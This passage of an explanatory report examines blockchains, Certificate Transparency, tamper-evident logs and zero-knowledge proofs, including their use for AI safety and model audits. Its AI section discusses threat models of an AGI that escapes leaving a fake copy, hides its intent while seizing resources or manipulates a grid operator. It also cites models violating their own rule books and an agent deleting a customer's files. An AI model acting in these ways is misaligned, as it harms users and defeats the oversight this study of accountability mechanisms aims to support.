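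Agencies could also have used another system to find duplicates. The Ukraine Cash Working Group's *Ukraine CWG Data Management* (2025) records that the Estonian Refugee Council had one running in March 2022, two months before Building Blocks arrived. The group, which coordinates cash aid in the country, estimates that all such systems together had saved US$207 million in general-purpose cash by the end of 2024. The savings came from agencies agreeing to compare their lists. A neutral-sounding blockchain may have made that agreement easier to reach, which would be a benefit, but Tonea and Palacios also found agencies that stayed away partly because they did not understand the technology.

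### A chart for deciding

In 2018, a buyer could decide whether a blockchain was necessary by using a decision chart from Karl Wüst and Arthur Gervais of ETH Zurich. DSHR's Blog (2018) quotes their definitions of two roles. A "writer" helps to maintain the ledger and add blocks to it, while a "reader" only submits or reads entries. Their paper, *Do you need a Blockchain?*, sets out six questions in order.

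1. Do you need to store state, meaning a record of where things now stand? If not, you don't need a blockchain.
2. Is there more than one writer? If not, you don't need one.
3. Can you use a trusted third party that is always online? If so, you don't need one.
4. Do you know who all the writers are? If not, an open blockchain may suit you.
5. Do you trust all the writers? If so, you don't need a blockchain.
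6. Must the public be able to verify the record? If so, consider a permissioned blockchain that anyone can read, and if not, a private one.

| Question | TradeLens | Building Blocks in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Stored state? | Yes, documents and the progress of each container | Yes, who has received what |
| Several writers? | Yes, if large carriers run nodes | Barely, with two full members in 2023 |
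| Usable trusted third party? | Arguably not, since the carriers compete | Yes, the agencies already rely on WFP |
| Known writers? | Yes | |
| Trusted writers? | No | |
| Public verification? | No | |
| Result | Private permissioned blockchain | No blockchain needed |

The third answer for TradeLens is open to dispute. If the carriers could have agreed on a cooperative like SWIFT, the chart would have ended there as well. Otherwise it leads to roughly the system that Maersk and IBM built. TradeLens therefore has a stronger case for having needed a blockchain than Building Blocks, yet it closed while Building Blocks is still running. These results don't contradict the chart, which tests only whether a project needs a blockchain, not whether its service will be useful or attract enough paying customers.

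In *Do you need a Blockchain?*, a reply to the two researchers, Gerard (2018) found the chart mostly plausible but a little too optimistic about blockchains. The software architect Doug Meil, writing in Communications of the ACM, gives similar weight to the second question. Meil asks who runs the computers in a private network, and what the point of a blockchain is if there are only a few computers or just one, but concedes that private blockchains may suit some cases.

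### The break-in at DigiNotar

The same kind of mathematics has worked much better against fraudulent web certificates. When a browser connects to a bank, it must verify that the public key it receives belongs to the bank. A certificate authority, a company that browsers trust, checks who controls the web address and signs a certificate that links the address to the key. Browsers trust many authorities, and nearly any of them can issue a certificate for nearly any site, so an attacker needs to break into only one of them.

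In the summer of 2011 someone broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. One covered Google's sites and let an attacker who controlled part of the network pose as Gmail, read a user's password and messages, and pass everything on to the real site so that nothing looked wrong. The security firm Fox-IT, which investigated, found that the certificate had reached about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. The attacker's identity remains uncertain, but using the certificate on this scale required control of network traffic, which suggests a state or someone working with one.

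DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July but did not disclose it. Google could not have known about the false certificate, because only the people under attack received it. The certificate became public in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Chrome. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Other sites had no such protection. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company went bankrupt within a month.

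Like the manifest, the false certificate made an untrue statement even though the mathematics was correct. It carried a valid signature from DigiNotar's key, so checking the signature more carefully would not have helped.

### How public logs expose a false certificate

In 2013, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, all at Google, published a remedy called Certificate Transparency. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs, whose operators can add entries but cannot remove any unnoticed. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, a promise to publish the certificate, usually within a day. The site then presents the timestamps along with its certificate.

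A log is a tree of hashes. The operator hashes each certificate, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash covers the whole log. To check that certificate 3 is in a log of eight, you need only three other hashes: the hash of certificate 4, the joint hash of 1 and 2, and the joint hash of 5 to 8. You combine these with the hash of certificate 3 and check that the result matches the final hash, which the operator signed. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a billion certificates needs about 30. A similarly short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, and an operator who has deleted one cannot produce it.

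None of this establishes that a certificate is genuine, because a log accepts a false certificate for Google as readily as a real one. Publication exposes the fraud because Google, the victim, can read the log and knows which certificates it asked for, so it can recognise a false one as soon as it appears. In Rwanda, by contrast, nobody who reads "mine 4, 70 kg" in an office can tell that the sack came from Congo.

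Google showed this in 2015, when it found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. An authority owned by the security company Symantec had issued it, and Symantec said it came from internal testing. Investigators later found wider problems, and Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's older certificates in 2018. Site owners can search the logs themselves or use a service that alerts them to new certificates for their addresses. Researchers and browser makers also monitor how the logs behave. In 2021 a log run by the company DigiCert no longer matched its own signed fingerprint because of a single wrong bit, probably caused by a hardware error. Outsiders noticed, and the log stopped accepting certificates.

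An attacker would prefer to keep a false certificate out of the logs. Browser makers could prevent this because they already decided which certificates to accept, and a site whose certificate fails in Chrome loses much of its audience. Chrome has required log timestamps for all newly issued certificates since April 2018. Apple followed that autumn and Firefox in 2025. Someone with a false certificate for Gmail must now either log it where Google can see it or leave it out and have Chrome reject it.

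Coverage is therefore very high for forged certificates from publicly trusted authorities, at least in these browsers. Neither TradeLens nor Circulor had anything similar.

Certificate Transparency is not a blockchain, because the logs do not have to agree with one another and each has a single operator. Wüst and Gervais's chart has no place for this design. Its third question leads either to a third party whom everyone trusts or, further down, to a group of writers who keep one another honest. A log needs only one writer, whom nobody has to trust very much because outsiders can check the work. An operator could still show one version of the log to a victim and another to everybody else, as with the dishonest election list. Chrome reduces this risk by requiring timestamps from at least two different operators.

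The protection does not cover software that ignores the logs, or certificates from an authority that a user or employer has added to a computer by hand. It also detects false certificates rather than preventing them, so an attacker may have a day or more before anyone reacts. DigiNotar's false Google certificate had been in use for weeks, so even a response after a day would have been a large improvement.

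Public logs expose unauthorized certificates only if someone checks them. Starting in February 2024, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's widely used internet lookup service, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for testing. Microsoft's software trusted Fina, but Chrome and Firefox did not. Cloudflare, which sells log monitoring to other companies, learned of the certificates only in September 2025, when other people pointed them out in the public logs.

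## Blockchain proposals for AI safety

In February 2019, while TradeLens was still signing up shipping lines, a researcher at a Boston hospital proposed using distributed ledgers, or blockchains, to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) from harming people. AGI here means AI that exceeds human abilities in general. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) calls ledgers "integral" to preventing that harm. Carlson feared that an AGI could improve itself within fractions of a second, too fast for people to step in, so the rules would have to be enforced automatically.

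The paper goes through published lists of ways AI could become dangerous and matches each danger to some of eleven requirements, which Carlson calls axioms.

1. People get access to AGI technology through market licences.
2. A ledger holds the AGI's ethics, meaning its basic values, so that nobody can alter, forge or delete them.
3. A ledger also holds its morality, which Carlson defines as using no force or fraud.
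4. A behaviour control structure has these values at its roots.
5. Every critical piece of hardware and software has a unique ID.
6. Each component carries a record of its correct settings, which other components can check.
7. Identity checks combine several factors with cryptographic keys and a ledger.
8. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, carry out agreements automatically.
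9. Key software modules run on a network without a central operator.
10. A ledger records who uses which component.
11. Petitions on a ledger help others to deny resources to an AGI that misbehaves.

Carlson counts eight of these (2, 4, 5 and 7 to 11) as ledger-based, though number 3 also uses a ledger. He presents the set as necessary and sufficient for "ensuring" safety, by which he means making each danger as unlikely as possible.

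### A rule that nobody can alter

Carlson's table of dangers includes an AI that fights for control of the world's resources, possibly while hiding its intent. Carlson proposes all eleven axioms as the answer but doesn't explain how they would expose the AI. For a related case, in which an AI escapes and leaves a fake copy behind, Carlson proposes identity checks on a ledger. These might reveal that the copy lacks the right key, but not what the genuine system is planning, because a hostile system can hold a valid key. The audit trail would help only after the AI had done something that left a suspicious entry.

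Another row describes an AI that manipulates people, for example by telling them "you need me to avoid global catastrophe". Carlson's answer is "transparent and unhackable ethics and morality" on a ledger. Suppose the ledger contains the rule against force and fraud, and the AI tricks the head of a power company into handing over control of the grid. Every copy of the rule would still be intact, but storing it on the ledger wouldn't have stopped the AI, because the AI's behaviour comes from its own software running on other computers.

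The AI may be able to gain control of the grid without breaking the rule. Carlson treats all voluntary exchanges as moral, and a manager would be acting voluntarily if the AI used true but carefully chosen statements to persuade them to hand it over.

The proposal relies on the fourth axiom to connect the rule to the AI's conduct. Carlson imagines a hierarchy in which every action follows from the values at the top. Today's language models aren't built this way. Developers write rules and train models to follow them, with uneven results. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tested seven models against each of two published rule books. The violation rate on Anthropic's fell from 15.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 percent for Sonnet 4.6, and the rate on OpenAI's fell from 11.7 percent for GPT-4o to 3.6 percent for GPT-5.2. Each comparison used the same rules for every model,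 so the differences came from the models and their training, though the older models may not have been trained on that exact text.

Other tests had worse results. In *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, all 16 models violated their own maker's usage policy, in 2 to 79 percent of runs. Putting the policies on a blockchain would not have changed these figures. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's rule book a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that manipulation is especially hard to measure because users may not notice it.

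Storing a rule book this way is useful, but it protects only the document. Anyone who kept the old hash can tell if somebody has secretly rewritten it.

Carlson concedes in a later table that the morality axiom "does not solve the case of super-persuasive AI", which undercuts the answer in the earlier table. The axioms alone also "do not seem to solve" the case of a single AGI that overpowers everyone else. Carlson's suggested remedy is to have many AGIs, perhaps 500, that must agree before the next generation can unlock its technology. This depends on most of them already being trustworthy and on nobody developing the technology elsewhere. Carlson also concedes that behaviour control may need much more development and that the set of axioms has no formal proof.

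A journal published Carlson's paper in July 2019 along with its peer reviews. The two reviewers asked for clearer objectives, a better structure and fewer large tables in the main text, among other things, but neither asked whether a ledger would stop the dangers listed in those tables. The journal version added a twelfth axiom, on game theory. Carlson's *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021) described a different tool, probabilistic proofs, as "the fundamental paradigm".

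### Four claims about ledgers

Later proposals addressed other threats. In *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) worry that a few companies decide how AI develops. They cite the 4,000 Google employees who petitioned against a military contract in 2018. Management gave up the contract but could reverse that decision at any time, because the employees had no vote. The three propose decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on decisions and whose rules run as smart contracts. They also suggest a public, unalterable record of AI accidents, similar to the sharing of safety data in aviation. All three worked at Algovera, which funds AI projects through a blockchain and paid for the paper.

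*Decentralised Governance-Driven Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) addresses disputes over who is responsible when an AI product harms a user. The product may combine one company's model with another's data and a third's software tools, so each supplier can blame the others. The paper proposes a permissioned blockchain with five smart contracts, which would register identities, stored data, operations, responses and rewards. A user who received a harmful answer could then trace which parts produced it. A ledger suits this problem better than Carlson's threat, because the suppliers have reasons to distrust one another and to rewrite records after an accident. But the paper leaves a prototype for future work, and a supplier could still record false data at the start.

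The three papers make four claims between them, and a ledger supports some better than others.

| Claim | What a ledger can guarantee | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | Later changes to the entries show | Whether the entries are true and complete |
| Shared decisions | The count follows published rules | Who holds the votes, and whether they choose well |
| Automatic enforcement | A program on the ledger runs as written | Whether anything outside the ledger obeys |
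| Identity | The same key made two entries | Who holds the key, and how they will behave |

Clifton and colleagues acknowledge several problems with shared decisions. One person can control many accounts, and a group that buys enough voting tokens can take over a DAO. If members must vote on a dangerous discovery, any of them could leak it. An informal survey of 422 DAO participants found that 79 percent were men aged 20 to 40, so DAOs may not represent everyone whom AI affects. An AI that ran its own DAO could also be hard to shut down.

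Public participation doesn't require a blockchain either. Members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model in the Collective Constitutional AI project, in which Anthropic took part. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on a standard set of principles.

### Votes that a model does not have to obey

That project is one of many examples in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues first published in June 2026. Most of its contributors belong to IC3, a research initiative on cryptocurrencies and smart contracts that industry partners help fund. These contributors would have reason to favour blockchains, which makes their doubts more persuasive.

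Suppose a DAO's smart contract lets its treasurer spend up to $100,000 a month, and the members vote to lower the limit to $50,000. If the contract links votes directly to its own settings, every computer in the network then applies the new limit and rejects a payment of $60,000, whether or not the treasurer agrees.

If the members vote that a language model must stop giving medical advice, the blockchain can record the vote but can't retrain the model, which runs in a company's data centre. Allen and colleagues say that for models outside the blockchain "this link is broken". Moving the model onto the blockchain is impractical because every computer in the network would have to repeat all of its calculations.

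They suggest that money might partly restore the link between the members' decisions and the model. A developer would deposit funds in a smart contract and forfeit them (a penalty known as slashing) unless it submitted proof that it had trained the model as the members decided.

- **A decision that someone can check.** "Leave these 5,000 files out of the training data" might qualify. "Make the model honest" would not.
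- **A proof of training.** According to the survey, existing methods lag far behind what the most advanced models would require.
- **A large enough deposit.** If ignoring the vote earns the company $30 million and the deposit is $10 million, the company comes out $20 million ahead by disobeying.

Even a valid proof of training would leave doubt about the resulting model. Allen and colleagues point out that knowing a model's exact training data is not enough to predict its behaviour, and that no generally effective method exists for finding hidden backdoors in a finished model. A company would also have to agree to the arrangement, and Allen and colleagues see little commercial incentive for leading developers to give up control.

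Enforcement is more realistic when what needs controlling is on the ledger. For example, if an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks) pays from a blockchain account, a smart contract can cap its spending. The cap holds even if the model behaves badly, but it only limits spending from that account.

### Identities and wallets for AI agents

Proposals in 2026 have concentrated on such agents. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, wants blockchains to let agents hold assets and trade as "economic peers to humans". Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, return to automatic enforcement, with agents writing the smart contracts that bind them as law. Each agent would also have a human owner who answers for it. Ruan and Zhang argue that if every agent is aligned with its owner, the society of agents will tend towards what humans intend. Aligning each agent with its owner is most of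 the difficulty, and owners may also want to harm one another.

The best-tested of these ideas is ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. It is meant to protect agents from hiring unknown agents that cheat, and it has separate registries for identities, customer feedback, and independent checks of an agent's work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May.

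| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a working service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no valid feedback once those reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

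Most of the more than 170,000 registrations made in under four months were placeholders, so the total overstates adoption. The registry for independent checks, which could provide the most information about an agent's work, was not yet running on any of the three blockchains. These are early figures, and Xiong and colleagues recommend changes to the standard that might improve them.

A permanent record of identity also has a more basic weakness, which is that an agent's owner can abandon one identity and cheaply register another. If an agent takes payment for a translation and delivers nothing, the bad reviews stay with the old identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes between a protocol identity and an economic identity, which is the lasting party behind it. ERC-8004 provides only the protocol identity. Requiring proof of a real-world identity would make it harder to switch, but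 users would then have to trust whoever checks the documents.

*AgentValve* (2026) notes that a good score also doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose. A spending cap would limit the loss even if the score were fake.

Agents can already pay without a blockchain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, mentions Mastercard Agent Pay, which lets agents use payment credentials within limits a person sets. Allen and colleagues think blockchain payments may offer lower fees and resistance to censorship, but ask supporters to show the advantage with numbers. They reject the idea that a wallet makes an agent independent, because its operator can still switch off the computer the agent runs on. Resistance to censorship could be a drawback for safety, because a bank can suspend a misbehaving agent's account or reverse a fraudulent payment, while a blockchain payment is normally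 final.

### Deleting an entry from an incident log

The claim about audit trails is the most promising of the four. Suppose an AI company keeps a log of incidents, and entry 17 of 40 describes an agent that deleted a customer's files. Months later, the company is seeking investors and wants to remove that entry.

If the log is an ordinary database, an administrator can delete the entry and renumber the rest. Backups and access controls protect against a careless employee or an intruder, but the company controls both. Linking the entries with hashes isn't enough on its own, because the company can recalculate the hashes after changing an entry. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) therefore requires AI systems that probe networks for weaknesses to store fingerprints of their logs outside the process that writes the log. Storing them elsewhere in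 the same company would not solve this problem. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log within the operator's own domain does not by itself "remove the operator from the trust model".

The company could instead sign each entry, link the entries with hashes, and send the latest fingerprint to a regulator, an insurer and a timestamping service every Friday. The recipients don't learn what the incidents were. If the company later deletes an entry, an auditor who recalculates the fingerprints from the log will find that they don't match the deposited copies. The signatures also prevent the company from claiming that someone else wrote the entries. The company can still delete Tuesday's incident before Friday's deposit, so daily or hourly deposits would be safer. The auditor also needs a legal right to see the log, because a fingerprint can't be turned back into an entry.

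A public blockchain is another place to deposit the fingerprints. Many unrelated computers hold its record, which is an advantage if the company might persuade a recipient to lose or replace its copy. Three independent recipients provide much of the same protection, because the company would have to persuade all three. Putting the full entries on a public blockchain would preserve them even if the company destroyed its own log, but would also publish customers' details permanently. A permissioned blockchain whose computers all belong to the company would again leave the company in control of the record.

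| Threat | Ordinary database | Signed log, fingerprints deposited outside | Public blockchain holding the fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company deletes or changes an old entry | Not detected | Detected | Detected |
| Company recalculates the whole log | Not detected | Detected | Detected |
| Company deletes an entry before the next deposit | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| One outside recipient helps the company | No outside recipient | Detected if another recipient kept a copy | Detected |
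| Company destroys the whole log | Contents lost | Loss shows, contents lost | Loss shows, contents lost |
| Entry was false from the start | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Company never logs the incident | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

For most companies, the signed log with several outside recipients would be enough. Designs for secure audit logs are older than Bitcoin, and *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) traces them to early work by Schneier and Kelsey and by Bellare and Yee. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which proposes a record of how public input affects AI systems, uses a similar log and says it "does not require a public blockchain".

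The problem in the last row of the table is the most serious, because a company that expects an embarrassing audit has a strong incentive to leave incidents out. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which does put fingerprints on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and protects only the events that reach the recorder. Recording every action automatically would leave staff less discretion, but someone would still have to choose which systems to connect and which events count as incidents.

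A better remedy is to involve people who know about an incident independently of the company, as Certificate Transparency relies on site owners to recognise false certificates. The company could give every customer who reports a problem a signed, numbered receipt. If the customer whose files vanished found no matching entry in the log, the receipt would be evidence of the omission. The public would still depend on an inspector or a whistleblower to learn about incidents that only the company's staff saw.

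## Zero-knowledge proofs for warheads and AI audits

A company may refuse to show an inspector its incident log or AI model because the contents are secret. Nuclear states refuse to show the inside of their warheads for similar reasons. A zero-knowledge proof could get around such a refusal because it shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Researchers have proposed these proofs for disarmament treaties since 2012, and in growing numbers for AI models since 2023. Others want to use them to check people's ages online.

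### Proving knowledge of a secret number

*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues on a panel at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, explains the idea with square roots. Here is a version with small numbers.

Alice wants to convince Bob that she knows a secret number without telling him what it is. Her secret is 10. Its square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, and she publishes 77 and 23. Anyone could find the secret by trying every number below 77, but the search would be hopeless with numbers hundreds of digits long. In each calculation, Alice and Bob keep only the remainder after dividing by 77.

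1. Alice picks a random number, say 5, and sends Bob its square, 25.
2. Bob tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, Alice reveals the random number, and Bob checks that 5 × 5 = 25.
4. If it lands tails, Alice reveals the random number multiplied by the secret, which is 50. Bob checks that 50 × 50 and 25 × 23 leave the same remainder. Both leave 36.

An impostor can prepare for heads or tails but not both, because anyone who could answer both questions could divide one answer by the other to get the secret. To prepare for tails, she could send 37 and answer 2, because 2 × 2 = 4 and 37 × 23 = 851 also leaves a remainder of 4. If the coin then lands heads, she needs a square root of 37, which she doesn't have. Her chance of passing is therefore 1 in 2 for one round, 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds, and about one in a million for twenty.

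Bob learns nothing about the secret. On heads he sees a random number, and on tails he sees the secret multiplied by a random number he doesn't know. He could even write a realistic record of the whole exchange by himself, by deciding each coin toss in advance and using the impostor's trick, so a real record wouldn't convince anybody else. Alice has to pick a new random number each time, because Bob could work out the secret if he saw both 5 and 50.

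A proof is **complete** if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. It is **sound** if a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one, and **zero-knowledge** if the verifier learns only that the statement is true. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing language models, requires all three properties.

Larger proofs also use **commitments**. A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes some data without revealing it, so the prover can't switch to different data later. A plain hash isn't enough if the data is easy to guess. If Alice published the hash of "yes" or "no", Bob could hash both words and compare, so she adds a long random number before hashing. More complex commitments let the prover reveal one part of the data, such as a single number from an AI model, and show that it was in the data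 originally committed to.

In a **non-interactive** proof, a hash replaces Bob's coin tosses. Alice prepares her opening messages for every round, hashes them together and uses the digits of the hash as the tosses. She can't fit the messages to the tosses, because changing one message changes the whole hash. But she can keep trying in private, and a computer would get through 1,024 attempts in an instant. Such proofs therefore need a much smaller chance that cheating succeeds, comparable to that of a hundred or more rounds. Anyone can check the finished proof without contacting Alice.

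### Comparing warheads without looking inside

Treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed weapons, which inspectors could count by their missile silos, submarines and bombers. A future treaty might also cover warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement. An inspector would have to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a warhead. The host might hand over a fake and keep the real one, and the inspector might use the visit to learn the warhead's design.

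The parties could agree to check a few properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but the host would then know what a fake needed to pass. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) favors comparing each object with a reference warhead. Earlier designs for such comparisons used an information barrier, an electronic system that measures the warhead but shows only a green or red light. The inspector has to trust that the host hasn't rigged the system, and the host has to trust that it contains no hidden recorder.

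*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) describes a method meant to verify warheads without measuring secret information about them. It uses a neutron beam and bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel containing tiny liquid droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, and the bubbles accumulate over several exposures. The tubes have no electronics that either side could tamper with.

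A detector might collect 1,000 bubbles with nothing in front of it, but only 400 behind a certain part of a real warhead. The host secretly exposes the detector beforehand until it holds 600 bubbles, so that it holds 1,000 after the measurement. The host prepares the detector at every position to reach the same total, and the inspector sees 1,000 everywhere, as both sides agreed in advance.

A dishonest host whose fake warhead lets 550 neutrons through could prepare a second set of detectors with 450 neutrons' worth of bubbles. But the inspector chooses which set goes behind which object only after the host has prepared both sets.

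| Detector | Behind the reference warhead | Behind the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared with 600 bubbles, to suit the reference | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Prepared with 450 bubbles, to suit the fake | 850 | 1,000 |

A cheating host escapes detection only if the inspector happens to choose the matching pairs, which has a probability of one half. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, slides for a Los Alamos talk, Glaser and Goldston (2015) give 50 percent confidence after one round and 95 percent after five.

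Real bubble counts also vary by chance, typically by about 32 either way for an average of 1,000. The prepared bubbles have to vary in the same way, because otherwise the amount of scatter could reveal how many neutrons came through the warhead. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, reports simulations that tested whether the method could still detect a fake despite this noise. The fake was a test object with lead rings in place of tungsten ones. With 60 to 65 detectors, the best test missed it less than 1 percent of the time while flagging 5 percent of valid objects, which the inspector would then test again.

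### The experiment with metal cubes

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) describe a small version of the system that they built at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. A pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a metal hood stood in for the warhead. The researchers sent neutrons through it towards a row of seven detectors. They ran each test ten times and added up the bubbles in the detectors, aiming for a total of 1,191 at each position.

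| Object under the hood | Chance that a matching object would look at least this different |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 47 percent |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Less than 1 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3 percent |

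The matching object gave counts that scattered around 1,191 roughly as expected by chance, so the inspector learned nothing noticeable about the pattern. Three of the four fakes were obvious, but the one with the aluminium cube was harder to judge because a genuine object would look this suspicious about once in 77 tests. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter test or more repetitions for differences of this size.

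They also worked out the odds for a larger inspection. Of *n* objects, one is the genuine reference. The host's best strategy is to replace all the others with fakes and prepare detectors to match. The chance that this goes undetected is at most 1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*), where β is the chance that an object passes when the inspector pairs it with the wrong detectors. With ten objects and β at 10 percent, the limit is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 19 percent. A second, independent inspection would lower it to about 4 percent.

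### Empty containers and hidden warheads

The method fits its threat model unusually well because both sides have good reasons for their demands and the same procedure addresses both. It also avoids the problem of the clerk who types a false mine number into a ledger, because the inspector watches the measurement and nobody enters the result by hand.

The reference warhead raises the input problem again, because the procedure proves only that the objects are alike. Marleau and colleagues point out that all the objects could match and still be equivalent to an empty container. The usual solution is to take the reference from a missile in service, chosen by the inspector. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), an experiment with a different kind of neutron measurement, also relies on a randomly selected weapon. A country is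 unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes if an inspector might choose any of them. But the reference is needed at every later inspection, so both sides must guard it for years to make sure nobody swaps it.

Even a genuine reference doesn't help inspectors find warheads that the host never declared. If a country owns 1,000 warheads and declares 900, all 900 can pass inspection while the other 100 stay hidden. Glaser and Goldston listed this problem in their talk as "(very) important, but not discussed here". A newer proposal, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), would give warheads digital "passports", which undeclared warheads would lack. Each passport would be a chain of commitments that covers the warhead's whole life and prevents the owner from rewriting its history.

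Marleau and colleagues also raised two practical objections. Each measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, so an inspector can't repeat it as freely as a computer repeats a calculation. And a failed test reveals secrets, so an honest host could lose them through an accident. If the warhead is slightly misaligned, its edges show up in the counts, and if the neutron source fails, the inspector sees the prepared bubbles, which are a negative image of the design.

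Glaser and Goldston suggested photographing the detectors and leaving the film undeveloped. The host would then check the detectors in private and release them only if they showed nothing sensitive. The film works as a physical commitment, because the inspector can develop it afterwards to confirm that the host didn't alter the counts.

The Sandia panel doubted that the method was a zero-knowledge proof in the strict cryptographic sense and thought it closer to older ways of matching objects to a template. But the panel valued the inspector's last-minute choice, which would also help with other kinds of detector. The most valuable part of a proposal named after a fashionable technique may not depend on that technique.

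No treaty has used the method, and the Princeton experiment involved no nuclear material. In 2015 the American Physical Society's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reported little progress since the *Nature* paper, and little need for it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons expired on 5 February 2026. Without a new treaty to replace it, inspectors have no warheads to check.

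### What someone can prove about an AI model

AI companies also have secrets to protect. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can be very expensive to produce, and its training data may contain private records. Outsiders without access to the weights or the data have to trust what the company says about what it trained and what it is running.

In 2023 Garg and colleagues published a way to prove that a model was trained by a stated procedure on a committed dataset. According to Liang and colleagues, early practical versions worked only for very simple models. Later researchers turned to language models and other threats. Qu, Sun and colleagues designed *zkGPT* to stop a provider from charging for a large model while secretly running a smaller one. Liang and colleagues hope to let auditors check claims about a model's abilities, fairness or safety without seeing its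 weights.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) sorts the existing systems into three groups by what they prove. The first group proves that a committed model produced a particular output from a particular input. The second proves that each step of training or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) used the committed data and weights. The third proves a single property of the training or the finished model, such as its score on an auditor's questions.

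To make any of these proofs, the prover first rewrites the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers. Most of a language model's calculation is adding up products, and a method called sumcheck can verify very long sums. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover's answer halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of a billion terms takes about thirty rounds. For operations that aren't sums, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

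Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model. AI chips gain much of their speed from using 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, this took about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The software could fit this on one processor only by handling the layers one at a time.

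### How long the proofs take

Xia and colleagues collected the times that developers had reported for their systems. A token is a word or part of a word.

| System | What it proves | Model size | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The main operations in one 512-token test | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
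| DeepProve | A whole generated text | 124 million and 270 million | 174 and 86 tokens a minute |
| Attestable | Generated text | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second |

The hardware, security levels and input lengths differ, so the rows don't form a ranking. All of these models are much smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

Generating text is harder to prove than reading it, because a model normally makes a new pass for every token it writes. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate from TOPLOC, another work on checking model output, that proving 2,000 tokens one at a time with zkLLM would take about 18 days. DeepProve avoids much of this repetition by proving the whole text at once. At 86 tokens a minute, it would prove 2,000 tokens in about 23 minutes, though for a model with about one-fiftieth as many parameters.

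Attestable's figure is by far the fastest and would make proofs practical for many everyday uses. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable called its benchmarks alpha and, as of 12 August 2026, had not said which proof system it used. Without that information, outsiders can't analyse whether someone could forge a proof.

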